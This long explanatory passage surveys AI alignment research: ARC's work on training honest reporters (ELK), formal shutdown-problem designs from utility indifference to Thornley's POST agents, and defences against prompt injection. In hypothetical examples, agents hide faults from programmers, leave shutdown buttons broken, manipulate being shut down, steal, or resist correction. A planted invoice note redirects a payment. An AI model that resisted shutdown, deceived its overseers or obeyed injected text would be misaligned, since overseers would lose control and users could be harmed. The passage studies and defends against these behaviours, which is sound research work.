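The breaker replies that the best model may not represent diamonds at all. It might describe only atoms, or things that people have no words for. Someone using it could predict every pixel in the camera's image and still not know whether the diamond was in the room, so they couldn't label the data. This is an ontology mismatch, meaning two models divide the world into different things.

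The builder may still be able to rely on people to recognise which parts of an unfamiliar model correspond to everyday objects. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program. Working out its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but once we had the program, we might recognise everyday objects in it much sooner. They can't yet say how people would recognise the right match for an arbitrary model. Until someone can, the builder again has no reliable way to tell translation from imitation.

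### Penalising the human simulator

None of the four ways of labelling the data rules out every version of the human simulator. The builder can penalise a reporter for how it works as well as for its answers.

A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dictionary needs one page for every million variables in the predictor, and that the model of human reasoning always takes 1,000 pages. The penalty then favours the direct translator when the predictor has fewer than a billion variables, and the human simulator when it has more.

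A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, though the breaker's case against it is less complete. The direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, while the human simulator may have to redo the reasoning itself. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

Another idea is to penalise a reporter for waiting until the predictor has worked out the whole video. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, whereas a human simulator has to wait to see whether the video will contain a clue, such as a tear in the fake picture. The breaker's counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe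 the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict what people will believe is therefore faster than an honest one, and it is wrong if the thief takes the diamond.

The builder can also compare the reporter's answers across many similar cases. It is suspicious if the reporter describes tampering exactly when a person could see it. The breaker suggests that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent too, but Christiano and colleagues call their own argument for this "very far from watertight". The breaker now needs much more elaborate assumptions than in the first round, which is a kind of progress, though no method has passed.

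### The case for the worst-case standard

The worst-case standard rejects a proposal over one plausible counterexample. It resembles the worst-case formula for adaptive attacks, but takes the maximum over ways an AI might work rather than over attacks.

The main argument for such a strict rule is that researchers may have no time to develop a replacement when a method fails. A method that relies on people catching an AI's mistakes might work well until AI surpasses people in some important area, and then fail quickly. If progress is fast, researchers may have little warning. They would do better with a method that works regardless of how capable the AI is or what it has learned.

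The strict rule may also make research easier. Paul Christiano, who founded the approach and co-wrote the 2021 report, argues in *My research methodology* that it's often quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can work with very simple imaginary AIs, because a method that works in every case has to work on those too. They can also reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

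Christiano guessed there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding an alignment method with no plausible story of serious failure. He would also consider it a success to find a simple case that defeats every method, because this would show which assumptions about AI a workable method has to make.

Even a method that passed wouldn't come with a proof of safety. Christiano expected, at best, some convincing arguments and several years in which people tried and failed to find a problem. The strength of that evidence would depend on how good those people were at finding problems. He thought practical work would still be necessary and would eventually need far more investment than the theory.

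### How plausible does a counterexample have to be?

Even in a worst-case analysis, the breaker's story has to be plausible. Christiano gives an example of a story that failed, in which an AI predicts everything, including what its own computer will do, by simulating the world atom by atom. This is impossible because the simulation would have to include a detailed simulation of the computer running it. He repaired the story by having the AI reason about only some parts of the world in unfamiliar terms. The revised story was more complicated but led to the same problem for the alignment proposal.

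When the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a story had to be, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. This low bar gives the breaker a large advantage.

Christiano compares this stage of alignment research to the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn part of a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. The comparison is historically fair, but anyone can check Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol by following six messages, while nobody can specify every detail of a story about a future AI. Two careful people may therefore never agree on whether the story could happen. Christiano accepts this difference, though he thinks the important details can usually be made exact in practice.

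### The risk of discarding useful work

In a comment on Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, TurnTrout sharply objected that the game encourages people to give up an idea whenever someone imagines a danger. After enough rounds, they may be exploring only a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space", far from how AI systems actually behave.

TurnTrout gives the example of taking a model that has learned from ordinary data and rewarding it for approaching diamonds. The model might come to value diamonds, or it might come to value whatever earns reward. A breaker would point to the second possibility and conclude that simple reward training doesn't work. TurnTrout would rather find out which training conditions lead to which result. Researchers can investigate that today, and they might find that a simple method is good enough.

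This is a strong objection to the worst-case standard as a rule for choosing research. The human simulator shows that one argument for honesty has a gap. Someone who then abandons the training method assumes that evidence can't fill the gap. But researchers could, for example, train many small reporters in different ways and count how often each kind appears.

Demski answered that the builder can respond with evidence, and that the builder's next move can be to run a test. TurnTrout largely accepted this and said the complaint was about how people had played the game, not about its ideal version. They still disagreed about how much a test can show. Demski doubted that results from today's systems would carry over to much more capable ones, and compared this to checking the ground on one side of a hill to learn what is on the other.

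### Playing the game with probabilities

In Demski's version, the builder and breaker cooperate to find a plan that avoids catastrophe. The builder is mainly responsible for not missing good plans, and the breaker for not accepting bad ones. A good breaker looks for a counterexample that rules out many similar plans. If the breaker can find only small technical objections, the plan is usually reasonable so far and needs more detail.

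This version doesn't need the worst-case standard. The builder can claim that a plan will probably work, as long as they state its assumptions and how likely those are. Suppose the plan relies on at least one of several coins landing heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With 10 coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the chance is small enough to ignore. Under a strict worst-case rule, the objection would succeed in both cases.

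An unlikely counterexample can still matter if it suggests many others, so the builder has to consider the whole group. If the breaker could easily describe 500 separate failures, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one of them happens could be as high as 50 percent.

Demski prefers plans with few assumptions, because each one is a way to fail, and also suggests using several arguments that don't all depend on the same assumptions. For instance, a builder might have three assumptions and three arguments for safety, with each argument relying on a different pair. If one assumption were false, one argument would still hold. If each assumption independently has a 90 percent chance of being true, a single argument has an 81 percent chance of holding, but the chance that at least one of the three holds is about 97 percent. Demski warns that such figures are easy to inflate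 by counting weak arguments as strong ones.

Demski also points out that when alignment researchers seem certain that an AI trained with rewards will try to seize its reward signal, as AIXI would, they are often only looking for ways a proposal could fail. If a plan relied on the AI seizing the signal, the same researchers would ask what happens if it doesn't. They are claiming that reward alone can't rule out either result, and Pope's complaint about untested beliefs has much less force against this claim than against a prediction.

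Estimates of how likely a system is to fail seem better than the worst-case standard for deciding whether to use it, since every real system could conceivably fail. The worst-case standard is still useful early on, when a counterexample takes an afternoon to find and nobody can give a sensible probability. But a proposal that fails it should remain under consideration until someone knows how likely the failure is.

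### The prize contest

After the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to take the builder's role. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new ways to train an honest reporter (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). A proposal had to handle every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it, but it didn't have to solve the problem. The top prize was for an idea the Center hadn't considered that either seemed especially promising or took a new idea to break.

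By mid-January 2022, 25 people had submitted 30 proposals, and Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 for eight of them. The Center had received 197 proposals by the end, according to its *ELK prize results*. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won $50,000.

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the picture goes up too fast for the camera to catch. Almost nothing has changed since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe".

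To apply the penalty, the builder needs to measure how much the world has changed, and the natural choice is to use the change in the predictor's internal state. The breaker supposes that the predictor stores what it knows as sentences. Adding the word "not" to one of them is then a tiny change inside the predictor that can represent an enormous change in the world. An honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty might favour the human simulator.

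Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is there or only seems to be, so its answers should be less helpful. But a dishonest reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. If the builder prevented that, the reporter could hide the information in answers that people can't check, such as those about the dark side of the moon.

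Other entrants would train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. This resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest because it needs only small adjustments. The breaker answers that a predictor might develop a completely new way to make predictions. The reporter would then need a new translation, and imitating people might be simpler to learn than that translation.

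The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to each of these ideas, but for the winning ones it had to make a further pessimistic assumption. So the 197 proposals weren't all failures. The better ones reduced the range of situations in which a reporter would learn to imitate people, and a developer who didn't need a guarantee might want to combine several of them.

Most of the proposals explored approaches that the Center had already considered, and the organisers were surprised by how similar many of them were. The similarity might mean that few good ideas are left to find. It could also be because the entrants had all learned about the problem from the same report.

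### The Center's research in 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. A reader's later review of *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center post that announced the work, noted that the problem was still open.

The Alignment Research Center now works on a more basic problem, which it describes as finding formal explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. In the vault example, someone who understood why the predictor forecasts a good-looking video could tell whether the reason was a diamond or a fake picture.

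*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's plan. The Center would record each new structure that forms in a model during training and use those records to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. It would then train the model to lower that estimate. Unlike ordinary testing, which detects only failures that occur during a test, this method might reveal a danger that no test had triggered.

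The estimate must not assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour someone has already observed. The account illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Give a number a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and try to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with a score of +1 and 480 with −1:

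- A sampling estimate assumes that the rest are similar, and gives 40/1,000, or 0.04.
- The Center's kind of estimate starts from the assumption that the scores balance out, and corrects it only for the numbers someone has checked. It gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

Neither method is always better. The second goes wrong if the scores don't balance for some hidden reason, and the Center's main bet is that someone can always find that reason and add it to the estimate. For an AI model, the second method has the advantage of not counting a thousand good answers as evidence about situations in which the model might behave differently.

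So far, the Center can estimate the average output of a simple kind of neural network from its internal settings more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. This works on average over networks with random settings. A trained network isn't random, and any dangerous behaviour would come from what training added. The researcher says the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single substantial example of this kind, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

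The plan still reflects the builder–breaker style. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals only which outputs it gives. If training could produce a network like that, nobody could find the danger by studying the finished network. To answer this counterexample, the Center plans to watch the training process.

The Alignment Research Center has spent little time on how to handle real-world data, or on deciding what behaviour the finished system should aim for, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the work. The idea closest to the vault problem, a detector for outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state it as an exact mathematical claim. In the meantime, the Center has started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks,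 where it can measure an entry's accuracy instead of arguing about whether a story is plausible.

Christiano, who heads the Center again after a period in the US government, now thinks there may be very little time. In a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. People would then have to judge proposals from builders they can't fully trust, and they could start with the counterexamples they already know.

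## Designing an AI agent that accepts being switched off

Proposals for an agent that accepts being switched off are easier to test on paper than proposals for an honest reporter, because designers usually write the agent's goal as a formula. The breaker can then often give a counterexample in a few lines of arithmetic that anyone can check.

An agent can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

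### The requirements

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. Such an agent lets the programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the fault, and preserves the programmers' control as it changes itself or builds other agents.

They then study a narrower problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should:

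1. shut down if someone presses the button
2. have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it
3. have no incentive to press it, or to get someone else to
4. have an incentive to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise do its normal work as well as it can

A machine that never does anything meets the first four, so the hard part is meeting all five at once. Soares and colleagues wanted a small problem that they could state exactly, and didn't expect anyone to fit a real agent with a button in this way. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, gives another reason to start with shutdown. A system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it is off.

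Soares and colleagues reject the obvious solution of penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because the agent would then search for forms of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They compare such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it burning bread.

### Making both outcomes equally valuable

Suppose normal running is worth 10 to an agent, shutting down is worth 1, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent does nothing, its expected value is 5.5. It could instead hide a fault from its programmers, which would reduce the value of normal running to 9 but cut the chance of a press to 10 percent. Its expected value would then be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, so the agent hides the fault.

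Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the agent now benefits from getting the button pressed. Doing nothing is worth 15 on average, while raising the chance of a press to 90 percent at the same cost is worth 18.9. An agent that can't reach its own button might do something alarming so that people press it.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) think that an agent that wants to be shut down could still be a good design. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of doing harm. They argue that its incentive to manipulate people isn't so serious, but they deliberately give up the third requirement.

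A shutdown reward of exactly 10 would balance the two outcomes until the agent's prospects changed. If good luck made normal running worth 50, the agent would again have a reason to protect itself, so the reward has to change with the agent's expectations. Armstrong (2010) looked for a way to do this in *Utility indifference*. In his motivating scenario, someone holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it doesn't care about the explosion.

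Soares and colleagues analyse a variation on Armstrong's technique. Write *N* for the value of normal running, *S* for the value of shutting down and *a* for the agent's first action. The agent's total value is:

- *N*, if nobody presses the button
- *S* + *f*(*a*), if someone does

The correction is *f*(*a*) = (expected *N* if nobody presses, given *a*) − (expected *S* if someone does, given *a*).

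In the example, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10 to the agent, the same as normal running. Hiding the fault would now give the agent 9 whether or not anyone pressed the button, so the agent has no reason to hide it. Once someone has pressed the button, later actions can't change the correction, and the agent does best by shutting down.

The flaw appears when the button needs maintenance. Suppose a repair would take 0.1 from the agent's normal work, and that the programmers rate a failed shutdown at −1,000:

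| | Repair the button | Leave it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
| Value of the shutdown before correction | 1 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 8.9 | 1,010 |
| Value if someone presses | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent leaves the button broken because the correction grows to cancel any penalty the programmers put on a failed shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any utility, however little, to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

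The same result rules out the fourth requirement. For example, an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop on command. It is equally careless about shutdown when it rewrites its own code.

Carey later showed that under a simple version of utility indifference, trivial details can determine whether an agent bypasses the button. The agent leaves the button alone if bypassing it would slightly lower its utility, but bypasses it if it can reuse the button's parts for something slightly useful.

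Soares and colleagues found another flaw, which they call managing the news. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press rises to 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button can't change how the coin landed.

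An arm and a coin are harmless, but an agent that couldn't reach its shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointing result, so that people would shut it down.

Armstrong's own version preserves shutdown behaviour, but its agent still acts as if it had false beliefs, and takes bad gambles as a result. Designers also can't tell an agent to protect its button above all else, because it might use enormous resources checking and rechecking that the button works. They need an agent that places only limited value on having a working button.

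### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. This uncertainty makes the off switch useful to the robot, because the human's decision to use it is evidence that the robot's plan was bad. A lightning strike would also stop the robot, but it wouldn't be evidence about the plan.

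The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the act is worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake:

- acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits, and it would give up as much as 4 units of utility to keep the switch working, whereas the agent with utility indifference wouldn't give up even 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never loses by waiting, and gains whenever it thinks the act could turn out either good or bad.

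Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10, or 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 as long as the human errs less than 40 percent of the time. In general, for an act of unknown value *U* that the human allows with probability *π*(*U*):

- the robot's incentive to wait = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E[ ] means the robot's expected value. The second part of the formula is what the robot gets from acting or switching off, whichever is better.

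Sometimes a robot should have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has the information it needs to act correctly, and the toddler might press the off switch for no good reason. An adult might also make a bad decision if the robot has seen something the adult hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players with private information. The paper also notes that a robot that avoids shutdown may be worrying even if it does so to increase the human's payoff, since a payoff formula can leave out some of what people care about.

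Designers also can't rely on simply making a robot less certain so that it defers more. A robot that is much less certain than the evidence justifies chooses badly, and the loss grows with the number of acts it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between too much certainty, which weakens the robot's incentive to defer to a fallible human, and too little, which makes it inefficient.

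### When the agent's uncertainty is wrong

Suppose a robot is 99 percent sure that an action is worth +10 and sees a 1 percent chance that it is worth −10. The expected value of acting is 9.8. The expected value of waiting for a human to allow or stop the action is 9.9 − 10*e*, where *e* is the probability that the human makes the wrong choice. If the human errs 2 percent of the time, waiting is worth 9.7, so the robot acts without asking.

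That is the right decision if the robot really is correct 99 times out of 100. But its confidence could come from a programming mistake, and then it will ignore the people who could have corrected the mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises this objection. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the general theory behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a plan is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. Only the human knows which value the plan has. In 10 percent of cases, the programmers have typed a plus for a minus in the robot's formula, so the robot believes the plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it follows the plan even if the human orders it to shut down.

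The error and the bad plan occur together in 5 percent of cases. The human loses 50 each time, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases, and can gain at most 2 in any other case, so the human would do better not to use the robot at all.

Soares and colleagues described a similar failure before the off-switch game existed. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being switched off by people who didn't want to be drugged, because it has no doubt that it should maximise satisfaction.

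One proposed safeguard is to have the robot obey for a trial period and test whether it can predict people's instructions. If it predicts them badly, it keeps obeying. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell two actions apart, such as shutting down and a harmful alternative. It correctly predicts that people will choose "the action", passes the test, and then always performs the harmful one.

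Carey also considers hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can then ask for the safe alternative and switch off any robot that ignores the request. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that knows about the hard-coding will, if it can, avoid any situation where it could receive the order.

Carey concludes that a shutdown button is for emergencies in which other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the robot's code being correct. The button should have its own small module, simple enough to verify, and the robot should have a slight incentive to keep the button even if its goal or beliefs are wrong. Karger and Schell had wanted a similar core for Multics. Carey thought a shutdown system like this was feasible but didn't have a design for its incentives.

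### Comparing only lives of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to make an agent accept shutdown even if its other goals are badly wrong. His standard example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If the proposal works, designers have to get only one fairly simple property right the first time and can correct the rest later.

A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent receives the shutdown signal, and its length is the time until that signal. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories, a property he calls POST.

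Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two cups of coffee will choose either one if it comes with a penny, but an extra penny usually won't settle the choice for someone who can't decide between two very different careers. The agent lacks preferences between trajectories in the way that the second person lacks a preference between careers, so making the longer trajectory slightly better doesn't give the agent a reason to choose it. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete.

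A real agent can rarely choose exactly when it will be shut down. It chooses between actions that make each length more or less likely. In Thornley's example, an agent can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it:

| | Total if shut down after one step | Total if shut down after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
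| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it.

This conclusion needs one more assumption, which Thornley illustrates with a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. If you don't prefer any of the flavours to another, you won't bribe the seller to change the odds. Likewise, an agent with no preference between lengths won't pay to change how likely each length is. With some further conditions, he proves that the agent ranks its choices by a different sum from an ordinary agent:

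- **Ordinary agent:** the sum, over every length *l*, of (probability of *l* given the choice) × (value of the choice at length *l*)
- **Thornley's agent:** the sum, over every length *l*, of (a fixed weight for *l*) × (value of the choice at length *l*)

The agent behaves as if it couldn't affect when people will shut it down, although it may know that it can. This is safer than giving it a false belief that shutdown is impossible, because it might discover the error or try to reconcile the belief with the rest of what it knows.

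The agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it can earn $1 now or $3 in the next step, and it gives equal weight to being shut down before or after that next step. Earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2, because the dollar counts in both cases, and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. Designers who expect to shut the agent down soon can give long lives little weight. An agent with utility indifference, by contrast, would make a long-term investment even if it was almost certain to be shut down before the investment paid off.

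Other researchers have reached similar ideas. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats each choice as a task paired with a shutdown setting, and requires that the agent's preferences about either one not depend on its preferences about the other.

### Random resistance and bad trades

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between a long life and a short one won't resist being switched off if resisting has even a small disadvantage, as long as the agent thinks both resisting and not resisting leave some chance of every length of life. A competent agent will think this, because if it treated any length as impossible, no later evidence could change its mind. It would choose at random whether to resist only if each action guaranteed a particular length.

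If an agent blocks its own shutdown by accident, it may not have to give up anything to do so. For example, an agent that makes paperclips might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because the site was convenient. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

The problem is harder if surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose the agent expects 10 paperclips, not 2, if it resists and lasts two steps. With equal weights, resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his example, this raises its chance of surviving longer from 10 percent to 10.01 percent. But his reply depends on what the agent believes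 about its own strength, and Carey's examples show how easily such beliefs can be wrong.

Another objection is that incomplete preferences lead to bad trades. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between either of them and B. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off. It can avoid this by refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it has given up. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that Thornley's agents would follow plans that were strictly worse than others available to them. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied with theorems meant to show that such agents needn't do this.

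This led to a further worry that an agent careful enough to avoid bad trades might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling, and commenters on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* discuss it. If the completed preferences favoured long lives, the agent would resist shutdown after all.

Thornley's later work partly avoids the problem. If every option leaves some chance of each possible length of time before shutdown, the agent's preferences between its actual options are already complete, and they don't depend on how likely each length is. The missing preferences matter mainly in training. He concedes that his agents still violate a standard axiom of rational choice, which could give them a reason to rewrite their own preferences. He expects this to be difficult and to use up resources, and thinks they would do it in the way that uses the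 fewest, which people would probably notice.

### Successors, theft and managing the news

The problem of successors remains from the first design. A paperclip agent might build helpers that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an AI to make a helper is to copy itself, and the copy would accept shutdown too. Making a capable helper that doesn't accept shutdown would probably require a separate training process, which people could watch for.

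That reply works for copies, but the control software in Soares and colleagues' building-site example isn't a copy of the agent. Thornley's agent has no reason to make the machines resist shutdown, but it also won't give up anything to make them obey unless its designers have taught it to value that. Nor will it give up anything to repair its own button if the repair only makes an early shutdown more likely. It therefore comes much closer to meeting the second and third requirements than the fourth.

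A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier version of the proposal, objects to the defence that an agent would build its successors openly because it plans for the case in which people never intervene. The commenter argues that this defence relies on the agent caring about extremely unlikely situations. If designers could make an AI care about such situations, the commenter says, they could use a simpler method, such as training it to predict what people would want it to do if humanity had agreed not to build AI until it was safe.

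The agent can also be reckless. Thornley gives the example of an agent that earns money for its user and can either work or steal:

| | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (1% likely) | $101 (99% likely) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (99% likely) | $102 (1% likely) | $3 |

Stealing is better by a dollar at each length, so the agent steals, even though people will almost certainly shut it down for it. Thornley replies that people can then retrain the agent to dislike stealing, and do the same for any other bad behaviour. This is a good answer for theft, where the user can return the money, but a much weaker one for harm that nobody can undo, because the agent has already done the damage by the time it accepts shutdown.

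Managing the news also reappears in a new form. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent can earn another $3. If the toss goes badly, the agent will run to the end and earn nothing more. If it goes well, people will probably shut the agent down before it can earn the money. The agent could build a robot in advance that would resist the agent's shutdown only after a good toss. A larger share of the cases in which the agent runs to the end would then follow a good toss, so its expected extra earnings in those cases would rise from $0.50 to about $1.33.

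Thornley's agent would build the robot if it were free. With equal weights, it would refuse if the robot cost more than about 42 cents, because it counts the cost at both lengths but the gain at only one. Thornley therefore suggests making such commitments expensive. He also points out that the agent has to act before the toss, because afterwards it would have no reason to pay to resist. His design makes the problem less likely but doesn't remove it, though he expects it to be minor in practice.

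### How much usefulness the agent gives up

Thornley suggests training an agent to have these preferences by lowering its reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, so that it learns to vary the length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues found that agents trained this way scored close to the maximum on the researchers' measures in simple coin-collecting games.

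Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. The measure compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 1,000. An agent that picks between them at random and collects every coin gets a perfect score, but it averages about 500 coins when it could have had 1,000 every time. The game's designer can make this loss as large as they like. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know about this problem and accept it to get the behaviour they want.

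The loss is real, but it doesn't apply to every way of staying in operation. Thornley defines length by when the shutdown signal arrives, so being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown. A rubbish-collecting robot with these preferences will still wait for a gap in the traffic. It only refuses to give something up to delay the shutdown signal, and the designers are trying to avoid an agent that would do so.

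Thorstad also doubts that designers need to accept this loss. A theorem of Thornley's shows that, under certain conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it kept running. Thorstad argues that the theorem leaves out what an agent would learn from a request to shut down. An urgent request to stop is strong evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares at all about what people want should then prefer to stop. Even an agent that is far from perfectly aligned can still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

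This is essentially the reasoning of the off-switch game, so Carey's objection applies again. A request changes the agent's mind only if the agent cares about people's wishes and interprets the request correctly. Thorstad says that anyone who expects agents to lack these qualities needs to argue for it, which is fair when the question is how likely a catastrophe is. But the designer of an emergency switch has to plan for an agent that lacks them, because that is when people will need the switch most.

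## Protecting agents that read untrusted text

Many AI agents read emails, web pages and files that strangers can write. This exposes them to prompt injection because a language model receives its user's request and everything else it reads as a single stream of text. Simon Willison, the programmer who named the problem, thinks this mixing causes it. He wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream and ignore them in another.

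### The threat model

*GreyZone* (2026) tests a banking assistant that looks up an invoice, reads the vendor's name and the total, and makes the payment. Whoever submits the invoice can add a note to it. Under its security policy, the assistant must not treat the note as permission to pay anyone except the vendor. In one run, the vendor was a company called Contoso, but the assistant chose Alice as the payee.

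In this threat model, only the user and the developer can give the agent instructions. Anything the agent reads during a task is information, even if worded as an order. The attacker can write part of what the agent reads, such as a note on an invoice or a code comment, but can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model.

The harm an attacker can do depends on the agent's tools. If an assistant can only summarise invoices, a note planted in one can make the summary wrong. If the assistant can also send money, the note may cost the user money.

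### Three kinds of protection

Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, filter what goes into or comes out of it, or design the agent so that untrusted text can't influence certain actions. These protections support different claims:

| Protection | Claim | What the claim relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model usually ignores planted instructions | New attacks resemble the ones in training |
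| Input filter | The filter usually recognises hostile text | New attacks resemble the ones it can detect |
| Output filter | Nothing on a stated list gets out | The list is complete and the filter recognises every form of each item |
| Limits by design | Untrusted text can't cause certain actions, even if it completely fools the model | The designer has traced correctly where untrusted data can go |

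Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend designing agents so that once they have read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose agents with more limited capabilities.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In a simple design, instructions in one hostile file could make the agent send other files to the attacker. In a safer design, a separate copy of the model reads each file and can only answer whether it is an invoice. The attacker can then do no more than get a hostile file counted as an invoice, which they could also have done by sending a real invoice.

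### How often trained models gave in

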